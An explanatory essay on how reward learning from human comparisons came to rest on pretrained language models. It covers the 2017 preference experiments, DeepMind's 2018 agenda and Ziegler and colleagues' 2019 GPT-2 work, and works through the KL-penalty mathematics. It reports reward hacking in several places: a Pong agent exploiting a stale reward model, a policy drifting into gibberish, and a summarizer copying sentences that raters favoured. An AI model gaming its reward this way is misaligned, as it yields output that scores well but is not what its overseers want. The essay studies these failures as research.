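# How language-model pretraining came to supply the existing data for reward learning

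## Reward learning and language-model pretraining in 2018

Reward learning is a way of training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system learns to behave in ways that the second model scores highly. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published on 19 November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed this method as a route to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users intend. The paper listed ten approaches that might make the method work on hard tasks, including reusing existing data and using natural language. Language researchers had meanwhile found that a network needs far fewer labelled examples for a new task if it has first learned to predict ordinary text. The paper mentioned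 this technique, called pretraining, only in passing. Within a year researchers were building reward models on pretrained language models, and that became the standard method.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as a camera image), takes an action (such as a motor movement or a keystroke) and gets a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives a probability to each possible next action, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Games suit this well because they come with a score. Most work has no ready-made function for scoring behaviour, including the examples Leike and colleagues give, which range from answering emails to running a business.

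Writing a reward function by hand tends to go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. A similar problem arises with text. BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality, is a poor stand-in for what people want from a translation, and Leike and colleagues warn that optimising such measures directly yields degenerate results.

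A person could demonstrate the task instead, but hardly anyone can show a robot with many joints and a non-human shape how to move. A person could also score the agent's behaviour live, but this is impractical when modern reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a reward model, a network that learns from a limited number of human judgments and then scores everything the agent does. For each judgment, a person watched two short clips of behaviour and picked the better one or called it a tie. Absolute scores would carry more information in principle, but people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing two clips.

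To get from comparisons to a reward function they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r(A) for the total reward that the reward model assigns to clip A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the chance for the higher-reward option is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. Chess ratings use the same principle to turn the difference between two players' ratings into the odds of a win.

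Training then needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If A is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person picked A and 1.31 when the person picked B. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before giving them to the agent. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make mistakes even on easy pairs. That assumption lowers the 73% probability to about 71%.

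### Robots and Atari games

Three processes ran at the same time in the experiments. The agent acted and improved its policy against the current reward model. The software picked pairs of one-to-two-second clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and sent them to a person. The reward model was repeatedly refitted as more answers came in. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task, and they typically took three to five seconds per pair.

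Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks using 700 human comparisons per task, and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, they used 5,500 comparisons per game and got mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no built-in reward, from 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour to give.

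The timing of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. When the team collected them all at the start and did not update the reward model afterwards, it captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what the model missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

All this learning started from random weights. Christiano and colleagues say so explicitly for the policy. The reward models were small (two layers of 64 units for the robots, a modest image network for the games), and the paper describes no training data for them except comparisons. It uses "pretrain" to mean fitting the reward model to the first batch of comparisons, with no unlabelled data, before the agent starts to learn.

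For games, there was little reason to want more. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, and concluded that further reducing the number of comparisons was already bringing diminishing returns. Their estimate depends on clips that a person can judge in a few seconds and inputs simple enough for a small network to learn from a few thousand comparisons. Summaries of news articles, for example, meet neither condition. They take longer to read than a two-second clip takes to watch, and a reward model starting from random weights would have to learn the meaning of words, the content of the article and the raters' preferences all from the same comparisons.

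### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Language researchers had long struggled with the shortage of labels. The answer they settled on in 2018 was to train in two stages, and the clearest statement of it is by a group at OpenAI, another AI laboratory. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, first trained a network on a large body of unlabelled text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), to maximise

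Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁),

the summed log-probability of each token given the k tokens before it. This is pretraining. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The penalty for a bad guess even has the same form as in the Bradley-Terry loss: minus the log of the probability given to what actually happened.

The second stage, fine-tuning, adds a small output layer to the pretrained network (here, the base model) and continues training all the weights on labelled examples of the task. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, the new layer turns the network's internal summary of a review into two probabilities. A reward model needs a single number instead, which is an even smaller change.

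Predicting text reduces the need for labels because it teaches a network much of what labelled examples would otherwise have to teach. For example, a network that gives "terrible" a higher probability than "superb" after the words "the plot made no sense and the acting was" has learned something about the tone of reviews without being trained to classify them. Radford and colleagues tested for this by appending the word "very" to sentences from film reviews and checking whether the pretrained network, with no labelled training, then gave more probability to "positive" or to "negative". Performance on this and several similar tests rose steadily as pretraining went on. The labelled examples therefore mostly serve to pick out which distinction the task is about, and only the small added layer starts from scratch.

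### Pretrained language models up to February 2019

Researchers had fine-tuned pretrained language models before 2018, but the results were disappointing. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, published in January, noted that a 2015 version needed millions of documents from the task's own domain to perform well. They blamed the training procedure, which either overfitted to small datasets or erased what the network had learned. Their method, ULMFiT, pretrained a network on about 28,600 Wikipedia articles and then fine-tuned it cautiously, for instance by unfreezing one layer at a time. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it also adapted to 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones.

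Pretraining helped less when labels were plentiful. It cut Howard and Ruder's error rate from 10.7% to 5.7% when sorting questions by type with a set of 5,500, but only from 5.5% to 5.4% on 120,000 news items. This is encouraging for reward learning, since human comparisons are nearly always scarce.

In February, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They kept the weights of their pretrained language model fixed while training on each task, and fed its internal activations as extra input to a separate model built for that task. This improved on the best earlier results in all six tasks they tried. On one of them, working out who did what to whom in a sentence, the model with ELMo scored about as well with 1% of the training data as the model without it did with 10%.

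OpenAI announced the model now known as GPT on 11 June 2018 in *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*. It used the Transformer, a recent network design that handles long stretches of text better than its predecessors, and trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. With it, Radford and colleagues beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 datasets. They also found that the same network averaged 74.7 across eight language tasks with pretraining and 59.9 without it. However, pretraining did not guarantee better results than older systems on small datasets. On one with about 2,500 examples, where the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, GPT scored 56% and an older system scored 61.7%.

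One of GPT's tests was very close to reward modelling. In the Story Cloze Test, a system reads a short story and picks the right ending from two. Radford and colleagues joined the story to each ending, had the network score each version separately, and used softmax to convert the two scores into probabilities. With two options, softmax is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. This application of the formula to a pretrained language model came five months before the DeepMind agenda and raised the best result on the test from 77.6% to 86.5%. It differed from a reward model in that the labels recorded the correct ending rather than the one someone preferred, and the scores were used to calculate a test result, never to train a policy.

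Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) followed in October and changed the prediction task. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. This makes a model better at understanding text than next-token prediction does, but less suited to generating it. On GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, BERT scored 80.5 against GPT's 72.8, and on the small dataset where GPT had fallen short it reached 70.1%. (These figures are from the paper's May 2019 revision, and the first version may differ slightly.) The most far-reaching finding was that bigger pretrained networks did better even on a task with only 3,600 labelled examples, where accuracy rose from 79.8% with the smallest version to 87.8% with the largest. Devlin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning adds too few new weights for a big network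 to overfit so little data.

BERT probably came too late to shape the agenda, a long paper finished in November, and the reference list contains neither BERT nor ULMFiT. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the agenda, very likely knew about GPT, OpenAI's best-known language result of that summer. They had written the 2017 paper on comparisons with Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and the agenda thanks Christiano and Amodei for detailed feedback. The three could therefore have known that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed for text tasks. But nearly all the evidence came from reading tasks, such as choosing a category, finding an answer in a passage or picking an ending. None of the four papers showed a pretrained model writing well at length, which a policy for most language tasks would have to do.

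That evidence arrived less than three months after the agenda. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a larger successor to GPT trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, and it could also answer questions, translate and summarise at a rudimentary level with no training on any of those tasks. The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, charted these abilities against model size and reported that the best language systems of the day used pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning. In September 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Radford and Christiano, combined that method with reward learning.

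## What the 2018 agenda said about existing data and natural language

### The scheme and its two assumptions

Leike and colleagues address only the problem of getting one agent to do what one user wants. They leave aside whose wishes an AI system should follow and how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Vika (2018) announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*. In the comments, Leike defended the narrow scope, arguing that the case of one agent and one user is the hardest technical part of alignment.

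The scheme has the same four parts as the 2017 experiments: a user, a reward model, an agent and an environment. The environment could now be a room or a computer with a mouse and keyboard, as well as a game. Formally, the environment is a decision process without a reward function. The reward model supplies the rewards, and it learns from the user's feedback while the agent acts.

The agenda describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The user then doesn't have to comment on everything the agent does, or work out which of its many small actions led to a good result. Researchers can also swap in a better agent when one becomes available. But the user's feedback is the system's only source of knowledge about what people want, and the agenda's diagram doesn't include films or books.

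The scheme depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well with fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog, when it has enough labelled data. The second assumption is that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gives the example of a backflip, which he can recognise on video but can't do. This assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as giving one, but Leike and colleagues think it holds again if the user also wants an explanation.

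The condition about labelled data matters most here. A person can label a photo of a cat in a second, but to judge a fantasy novel, one of the agenda's examples, the user would have to read the whole book. The agenda's most ambitious solution is recursive reward modelling, in which simpler AI systems help the user to judge. For the novel, these helpers would summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. These are all language tasks, and each helper would also have to learn its task from human feedback.

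### Ten approaches to five challenges

Leike and colleagues name five problems that could stop reward modelling from working on harder tasks. People may be unable to give enough feedback at a reasonable cost. The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data, a problem that the authors call feedback distribution. The agent may hack the reward. Some outcomes are so bad that the agent must avoid them even once, such as an email that a personal assistant should never write. And an agent with a correct reward may still fail to learn the right behaviour, which the authors call the reward-result gap. They then match ten approaches to the problems that each is meant to address:

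| Approach | Amount of feedback | Feedback distribution | Reward hacking | Unacceptable outcomes | Reward-result gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Off-policy feedback | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Leveraging existing data | ✓ | | | | |
| Hierarchical feedback | ✓ | | | | |
| Natural language | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Side-constraints | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
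| Adversarial training | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Uncertainty estimates | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Inductive bias | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |

Existing data has one tick, for the amount of feedback, which five other approaches also have. Natural language has two, for the amount of feedback and for feedback distribution.

The ticks are a rough guide, and the agenda's text sometimes supports more of them. For example, the agenda suggests using natural language for off-policy feedback, which is feedback about situations the agent has never reached, because people learn about bad outcomes from stories. It cites a 2016 paper by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison on using stories to teach human values to AI, and cites the same paper in its section on existing data. By that reasoning, both natural language and existing prose should help to prevent unacceptable outcomes, but neither has a tick for this.

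### Existing data in four sentences and a footnote

The section on existing data (5.3) is the shortest of the ten, at about 80 words. Its first point is that people have already made a large amount of video and prose. Video comes first, which is unsurprising because the paper's standard example of an observation is a camera image.

Leike and colleagues then write that most of this material lacks high-quality text annotations and therefore can't serve directly as reward labels. This makes sense for video, since a clip of someone cooking comes without a description of what the cook was trying to make or how well it turned out. The point is odd for prose, which is already text. A page of prose instead lacks a judgment of how good it is, or a record of what the writer was asked for.

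The third sentence makes the boldest claim, that the material nevertheless contains a lot of useful information about human intentions, and again cites Riedl and Harrison. If so, a system could learn a good deal about what people want before any user gave it feedback, but the agenda doesn't pursue this idea.

In the last sentence, the agenda proposes annotating the data by hand or using it for unsupervised learning. It gives two examples of the latter, "unsupervised pretraining" and third-person imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by watching someone else do it. It cites a paper for imitation learning but none for pretraining. It doesn't discuss whether to pretrain the reward model or the policy, what to pretrain it on, or how many human judgments this might save.

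Annotation gets more detail, in a footnote that estimates its cost:

500,000 hours of film × 10 hours of work per hour of film × $10 per hour of work = $50 million.

The 500,000 hours are the combined length of all films over 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, or about 57 years of continuous viewing. Annotating them would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 full-time staff. The agenda presumably includes this estimate to show that a large company could afford the work.

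It is less clear whether the money would be well spent. In 5 million hours, raters could make 3.6 billion comparisons at five seconds per pair of clips, the slower end of the raters' pace in 2017. Those comparisons would concern the agent's own behaviour, whereas the film annotations would concern actors.

The sum also shows that the agenda treated existing data mainly as raw material for labelling. All of the cost is human labour, and it rises in proportion to the amount of material, since every hour of film costs the same $100. The footnote gives no estimate for prose or computing. Pretraining, by contrast, requires no annotation, and all of its expense is in computing.

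### Natural language as instruction and feedback

The section on natural language (5.5) is several times longer and much more specific. An agent may have many goals in the same environment, and people find it easiest to state a goal in words. Leike and colleagues therefore propose replacing the reward function r(h) with r(h, c), where h is the history of what the agent did and saw and c is a written instruction such as "put the red block on the blue one". The same history can then score well under one instruction and badly under another, so one reward model can serve many tasks. This approach had already worked for simple agents in a grid world, in experiments that Leike helped to run.

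The agenda also says that sending instructions to the agent through a separate channel should improve security, because they would be easier to protect and harder to fake than instructions that arrive among its observations. A language model doesn't get this protection automatically, since instructions and everything else reach it as tokens in one sequence.

The 2018 agenda also discusses making language more central to the agent's design and training, and gives three advantages of doing so. One is that people naturally give feedback in words. If a system could translate their remarks into the rigid format of the reward model's training data, people could give feedback much more efficiently. A remark like "this is accurate but leaves out who won" contains more information than a choice between two summaries.

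But a system that starts from scratch can't understand the remark. The agenda raises this difficulty earlier, in section 3.1, which asks how an algorithm can learn to interpret feedback if it doesn't already know how. It suggests beginning with established forms of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and extending the range step by step. It doesn't mention starting with a model that has already learned to read, although the advantage largely depends on having one.

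Rohin Shah raised a different doubt in the Alignment Newsletter when the agenda came out. He considered reward functions unintuitive for people to work with, and suspected that if agents could work with natural language, he would not want anyone to translate it into a reward function and optimise that. The objection has some force, because a single number discards the reasons that a remark contains. But a reward lets an agent search for solutions that the user could never have described, and the agenda aims to keep that possibility.

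Leike and colleagues also suggest that a system might generalise better, and in ways people find easier to predict, if its internal representations use language. If the training data cover the space of natural-language paragraphs densely enough, they add, very few inputs will be unlike anything the reward model has seen. No practical number of human comparisons could provide that coverage. If the 5,500 comparisons used for an Atari game in 2017 had each been between two paragraphs, they would have covered at most 11,000 paragraphs. The coverage would have to come from existing prose, which Leike and colleagues discuss two sections earlier without making the connection. Even then, human judgments about the paragraphs would still be sparse, so the reward model could make mistakes on familiar-looking text.

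The agenda's source for the idea about internal representations is *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017). The system in that paper first learns to turn a description into a predictor, such as a classifier that picks out the images that fit the description. Given a few examples of a new concept, it then searches for the description whose predictor fits them best, and uses that predictor from then on. This worked better than methods that went straight from examples to outputs. The paper's thesis is that language learning is a powerful, general-purpose kind of pretraining, even for tasks that don't directly involve language.

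Leike and colleagues cite *Learning with Latent Language* twice, both times for its use of language inside a model, not for its thesis about pretraining. The paper would have been an imperfect guide anyway, because its pretraining still needed annotations, in the form of descriptions that people had attached to other learning problems, while GPT needed only the text.

The remaining advantage is interpretability, since words may explain an abstract concept better than the pictures researchers often use to show what a network has learned. Leike and colleagues warn that a reward model's internal representations probably won't match short phrases unless someone trains it for that purpose. They add that this training must avoid producing rationalisations, which are plausible explanations that don't reflect how the model arrived at its score. This advantage isn't in the table because interpretability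 isn't one of the five challenges.

### Passages closer to how pretraining works

The agenda's best explanation of why pretraining would help comes in its discussion of the amount of feedback (section 4.1). Leike and colleagues note that even a lookup table could represent the correct reward function if it had unlimited data of the right kind. In practice, people can produce only a limited amount of data, so it matters how well a model generalises from it.

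The agenda then conjectures that alignment may be easier for agents that have already learned a broad range of real-world tasks, if those tasks require concepts closely related to what users want. Examples of these concepts include theory of mind (understanding what others think and want), cooperation and fairness. Explaining a goal to an agent that has these concepts could take much less effort than teaching the concepts from scratch.

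This is essentially the argument for pretraining and fine-tuning, except that in the conjecture the agent learns the concepts from real-world tasks instead of text. The paper starts from the observation that real-world tasks have no reward function, so it's unclear how an agent would become good at a broad range of them before anyone had solved the problem of rewards. Games have scores, but they're unlikely to teach an agent much about fairness. Pretraining on text avoids the need for a reward function because the next word is always available as the right answer.

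Leike made a similar comparison in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, when he was head of alignment at OpenAI. He said that language models know a great deal about people and that fine-tuning them takes fairly little data. A few years earlier, he said, the likely path had seemed to be agents that learned from a large collection of games, and these might have become very capable without deeply understanding language or what people care about. He was by then working on language models, which may have coloured his recollection, but it fits the agenda he co-wrote in 2018. In the same interview, Leike agreed that a model can understand what people want without caring about it. The 2018 conjecture concerns only the effort of explaining a goal, so it doesn't cover that problem.

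After stating the conjecture, Leike and colleagues warn that agents that don't share human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways, and that more labelled data may not be enough to prevent this. An inductive bias is whatever makes a model generalise in one way rather than another when both fit its training data. In section 5.10, they call the reward model's inductive bias crucial, because nobody can train the model on every possible outcome.

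The 2018 agenda notes that standard components of modern neural networks extrapolate linearly far beyond the training data, so estimated rewards can head towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. For example, a reward model that has learned from ordinary clips that a faster robot is better may give far too high a score to an extremely fast one.

The 2018 agenda says that inductive bias depends on a network's architecture, activation functions and training procedure. Most of the remedies it lists are changes to the architecture, such as modular networks, graph structure and external memory. Pretraining is part of the training procedure. It gives the network a starting point from which some generalisations are much easier to reach than others, which is a large part of why fine-tuning works with few labels. If the agenda had classified pretraining as a source of inductive bias, its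 figure would have shown pretraining as addressing three challenges: the amount of feedback, the feedback distribution and the reward-result gap.

Imitation learning appears among the alternatives to reward modelling (7.1), and it matters here because next-token prediction is a kind of imitation. The model learns to continue a text as its human author did. Leike and colleagues give four reasons for doubting imitation:

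- Experts have to supply the demonstrations, which may cost much more than feedback from non-experts.
- People's actions reveal little of the thinking behind them.
- Learned behaviour may generalise less well than a learned reward function.
- A perfect imitator is only as good as its source.

The authors conclude that imitation is unlikely to be competitive in the longer term.

Existing text weakens the objection about cost, because experts have already written a lot of it for their own purposes. It also weakens the objection about hidden thinking, since people often write down their reasoning, though they leave out much of it. The limit on performance still applies and is arguably worse, because a model that imitates all kinds of writers will imitate bad ones too. The model has to learn from something else which kind of writing the user wants.

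Reward learning can do that, so the two methods work well in sequence. The 2018 agenda came close to this idea. It described imitation as a strong alternative to its own approach and said imitation might be a "stepping stone", but only in the sense that imitation-trained agents could work as research assistants on other alignment projects. It didn't propose a network that starts as an imitator and then becomes the policy or the reward model.

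### Was pretraining a minor item?

A reader could judge how well the agenda anticipated later work by whether it named an approach, how much weight it gave that approach, and whether it predicted how the approach would work.

The 2018 agenda does well on the naming test because it mentions both pretraining and natural language. But this is the easiest of the three tests, particularly for a paper that lists ten approaches with several variants each.

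It is harder to judge how much weight Leike and colleagues gave each direction, because they never ranked the ten. They called them all directions to explore and wrote that more research would have to show which were fruitful. "Minor" would therefore misreport their opinion, but it fairly describes the attention they gave to pretraining, which gets half a clause and no citation. The reference list includes BLEU and a paper on human feedback for sequence-to-sequence models, the type then common in machine translation, but not GPT, ELMo or BERT. Alec Radford, the lead author of the GPT paper, appears only as a co-author of papers on image generation and on a reinforcement learning algorithm.

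The agenda's closing discussion is stronger evidence. It says the approach can benefit from progress in supervised learning, for the reward model, and in reinforcement learning, for the policy, but it doesn't mention unsupervised learning. The agenda recommends experiments with reinforcement learning agents in games and simulated environments.

Short accounts from the time give the same impression. Vika's announcement mentions natural language as a future form of feedback but doesn't mention existing data. The summary in the Alignment Newsletter mentions neither. *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019), a set of slides from early that year, presents the two assumptions and recursive reward modelling but doesn't mention existing data or pretraining. These omissions alone are weak evidence, since any summary has to leave out most of the ten approaches.

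The November 2018 agenda contained most of the ideas behind using pretrained language models for reward learning. It said that existing prose contains information about human intentions, that prior concepts could make a reward function easier to teach, and that dense coverage of language could make unfamiliar inputs rare. But these remarks appeared in separate sections, and the agenda did not combine them into a plan to take a network like GPT, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and fit it to human comparisons.

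Thirteen months later, in the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike associated fine-tuning language models with OpenAI and the research group Ought, and said his own team had "a special focus on agents".

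## The first reward models built on a pretrained language model

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues replaced GPT-2's output layer with one that gives a single number, and trained the network on human comparisons. They explained only briefly why they started from a pretrained network, saying that the reward model "needs to understand language". Most earlier work on reward learning had used simulated environments, and they wanted to move it to text because people usually explain complicated goals in words. They also argued that schemes such as recursive reward modelling require people and models to communicate. They cited the 2018 agenda and thanked Jan Leike for comments.

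### Two copies of GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues made two copies of a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. One copy became the policy, which writes the text. They turned the other into the reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a randomly initialised layer that converts the network's last internal representation, a list of 1,280 numbers, into a score. Only about 1,300 of the reward model's weights therefore started from scratch.

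Raters hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a passage with four possible continuations, or an article with four possible summaries, and picked the best one. Much of the work lies in reading the passage, so a choice among four options makes better use of a rater's time than a choice between two. The formula for four options extends the Bradley-Terry model:

P(option b is best) = e^(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ e^(r(x, yᵢ)),

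where x is the passage, the yᵢ are the four options and r is the reward model's score. The loss has the same form as for pairs. When all four scores are equal, each option has a probability of 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen option scores 2 points more than each of the others, its probability is 71% and the loss falls to 0.34. The team went through the labels only once, to avoid overfitting such a large network to so little human data.

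They then trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. In each run, the policy generated two million texts and the reward model scored them all, whereas people had labelled at most 60,000 sets of options. The team tried using one network as both policy and reward model, to save computing and in the hope that learning to generate text would also improve the scoring. Because there were so few labels, the shared network needed many passes through them to match the amount of policy training, and it overfitted. After that, the team used two separate networks that started from the same pretrained model.

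### The KL penalty

A policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score soon stops writing coherent English. In a run without any other constraint, the policy produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The reward model was trained on text that GPT-2 had written, so its scores for strings like this were unreliable and sometimes high.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a modified reward:

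R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to text y after passage x, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the base model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy is 20 times as likely as the base model to write a sentence. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the sentence's reward.

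The average log-ratio over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero only when they are identical. The method came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to tune a network with rewards based on music theory.

On the task of writing happy continuations, the team adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10. The continuations were about 24 tokens long, so the divergence was about 0.42 per token. This means the policy was on average only about 1.5 times as likely as GPT-2 to choose each of its tokens, but over a whole sentence that was enough to change the mood.

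The penalty preserves variety in the policy's output and keeps it close to the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably. On the style tasks, raters judged only how happy or how descriptive a continuation was, so the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The team did not have to collect comparisons about coherence, because GPT-2 had already learned it from ordinary prose.

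### The optimal policy

The best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form. For a given passage, the aim is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ρ(y)).

The reward r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The quantities ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

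π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The term β log Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. The optimal policy's probability for each text is therefore the base model's probability multiplied by an exponential function of the reward, then rescaled.

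Suppose there are three possible answers and β = 1:

| Answer | Base-model probability | Reward | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.59 |

The best answer, C, goes from least likely to most likely, and the average reward rises from 0.6 to 2.0. Always choosing C would give a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2.3, for a net reward of 0.7, compared with 1.23 for the optimal policy.

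Now suppose the base model almost never writes C:

| Answer | Base-model probability | Reward | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3999 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The reward makes C far more likely than it was, but the policy will still write it only about once in a thousand tries. C would need a reward of about 9.7 to get half of the probability. A smaller β would also make C more likely, but PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy produces during training, and it will seldom produce C.

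Pretraining therefore supplies both the features from which the reward model calculates r and the starting probabilities ρ, which the reward can only reweight. The 2018 agenda's conjecture about agents that already have the right concepts is close to the point about features, but the agenda has no counterpart to ρ.

The formula describes the target of training, but real policies fall short of it. Ziegler and colleagues checked this with a smaller GPT-2 and an artificial reward they could calculate exactly. After two million texts, the policy's reward was clearly below the optimum for the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap.

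They also discovered by accident how independent the two contributions are. A coding mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy pursued the worst-rated text while staying close to natural language. The raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit continuations, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The text was fluent throughout because the base model supplied the fluency regardless of the reward's sign.

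Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward model is perfect. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models, because it degenerates without the penalty and other methods of moving a model towards a target distribution work well without it. The Bayesian reading usefully corrects the idea that the reward alone determines what the tuned model writes. The reward still matters, though, since raters usually liked text from untuned GPT-2, which is the prior alone, much less than text from the tuned model.

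### Results on style and summaries

For the style tasks, the policy continued excerpts from books, and raters picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation. Ziegler and colleagues found that raters preferred the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference, as the model tuned on 5,000 still won 48% of contests against the one tuned on 20,000 for happiness and 47% for description. Results got worse only with fewer than 5,000 comparisons.

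That is slightly fewer comparisons than Christiano and colleagues had used for a single Atari game in 2017, although a choice among four options gives more information than a choice between two. So few were probably enough because GPT-2 already represented the tone of a passage. Ziegler's team cited earlier work in which Alec Radford and two co-authors showed that a network trained to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

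The team also tried a ready-made substitute for human feedback, a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. The policy that learned from 5,000 human comparisons beat the one that learned from the classifier in 77% of cases. Reviews already include a judgment, but it is about a product, and a cheerful scene in a novel doesn't read much like a positive product review.

Summarization was harder than style. The team used CNN and Daily Mail news articles and posts from the forum Reddit, where writers often add their own summary after the letters TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). They collected up to 60,000 labels for each dataset and had to keep collecting new ones as the policy changed, whereas for style, labels on the original GPT-2's output had been enough.

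Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the ones people had written in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. But the policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and these made up 71% of its sentences for Reddit and 98% for news. A trivial program that copies the first three sentences of the source beat the policy in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

The policy copied selectively. It copied the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or a filler such as "hi" or "okay". Untuned GPT-2 skipped greetings too, so the reward model may have added only the tendency to copy.

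The one advantage of copying was accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased more, and often mixed up names or joined facts that didn't belong together.

### From the quantity of labels to their quality

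The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so the preference for copied sentences partly followed from the instructions. That doesn't explain why raters liked copied text so much better than human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because this was a quick way to check accuracy.

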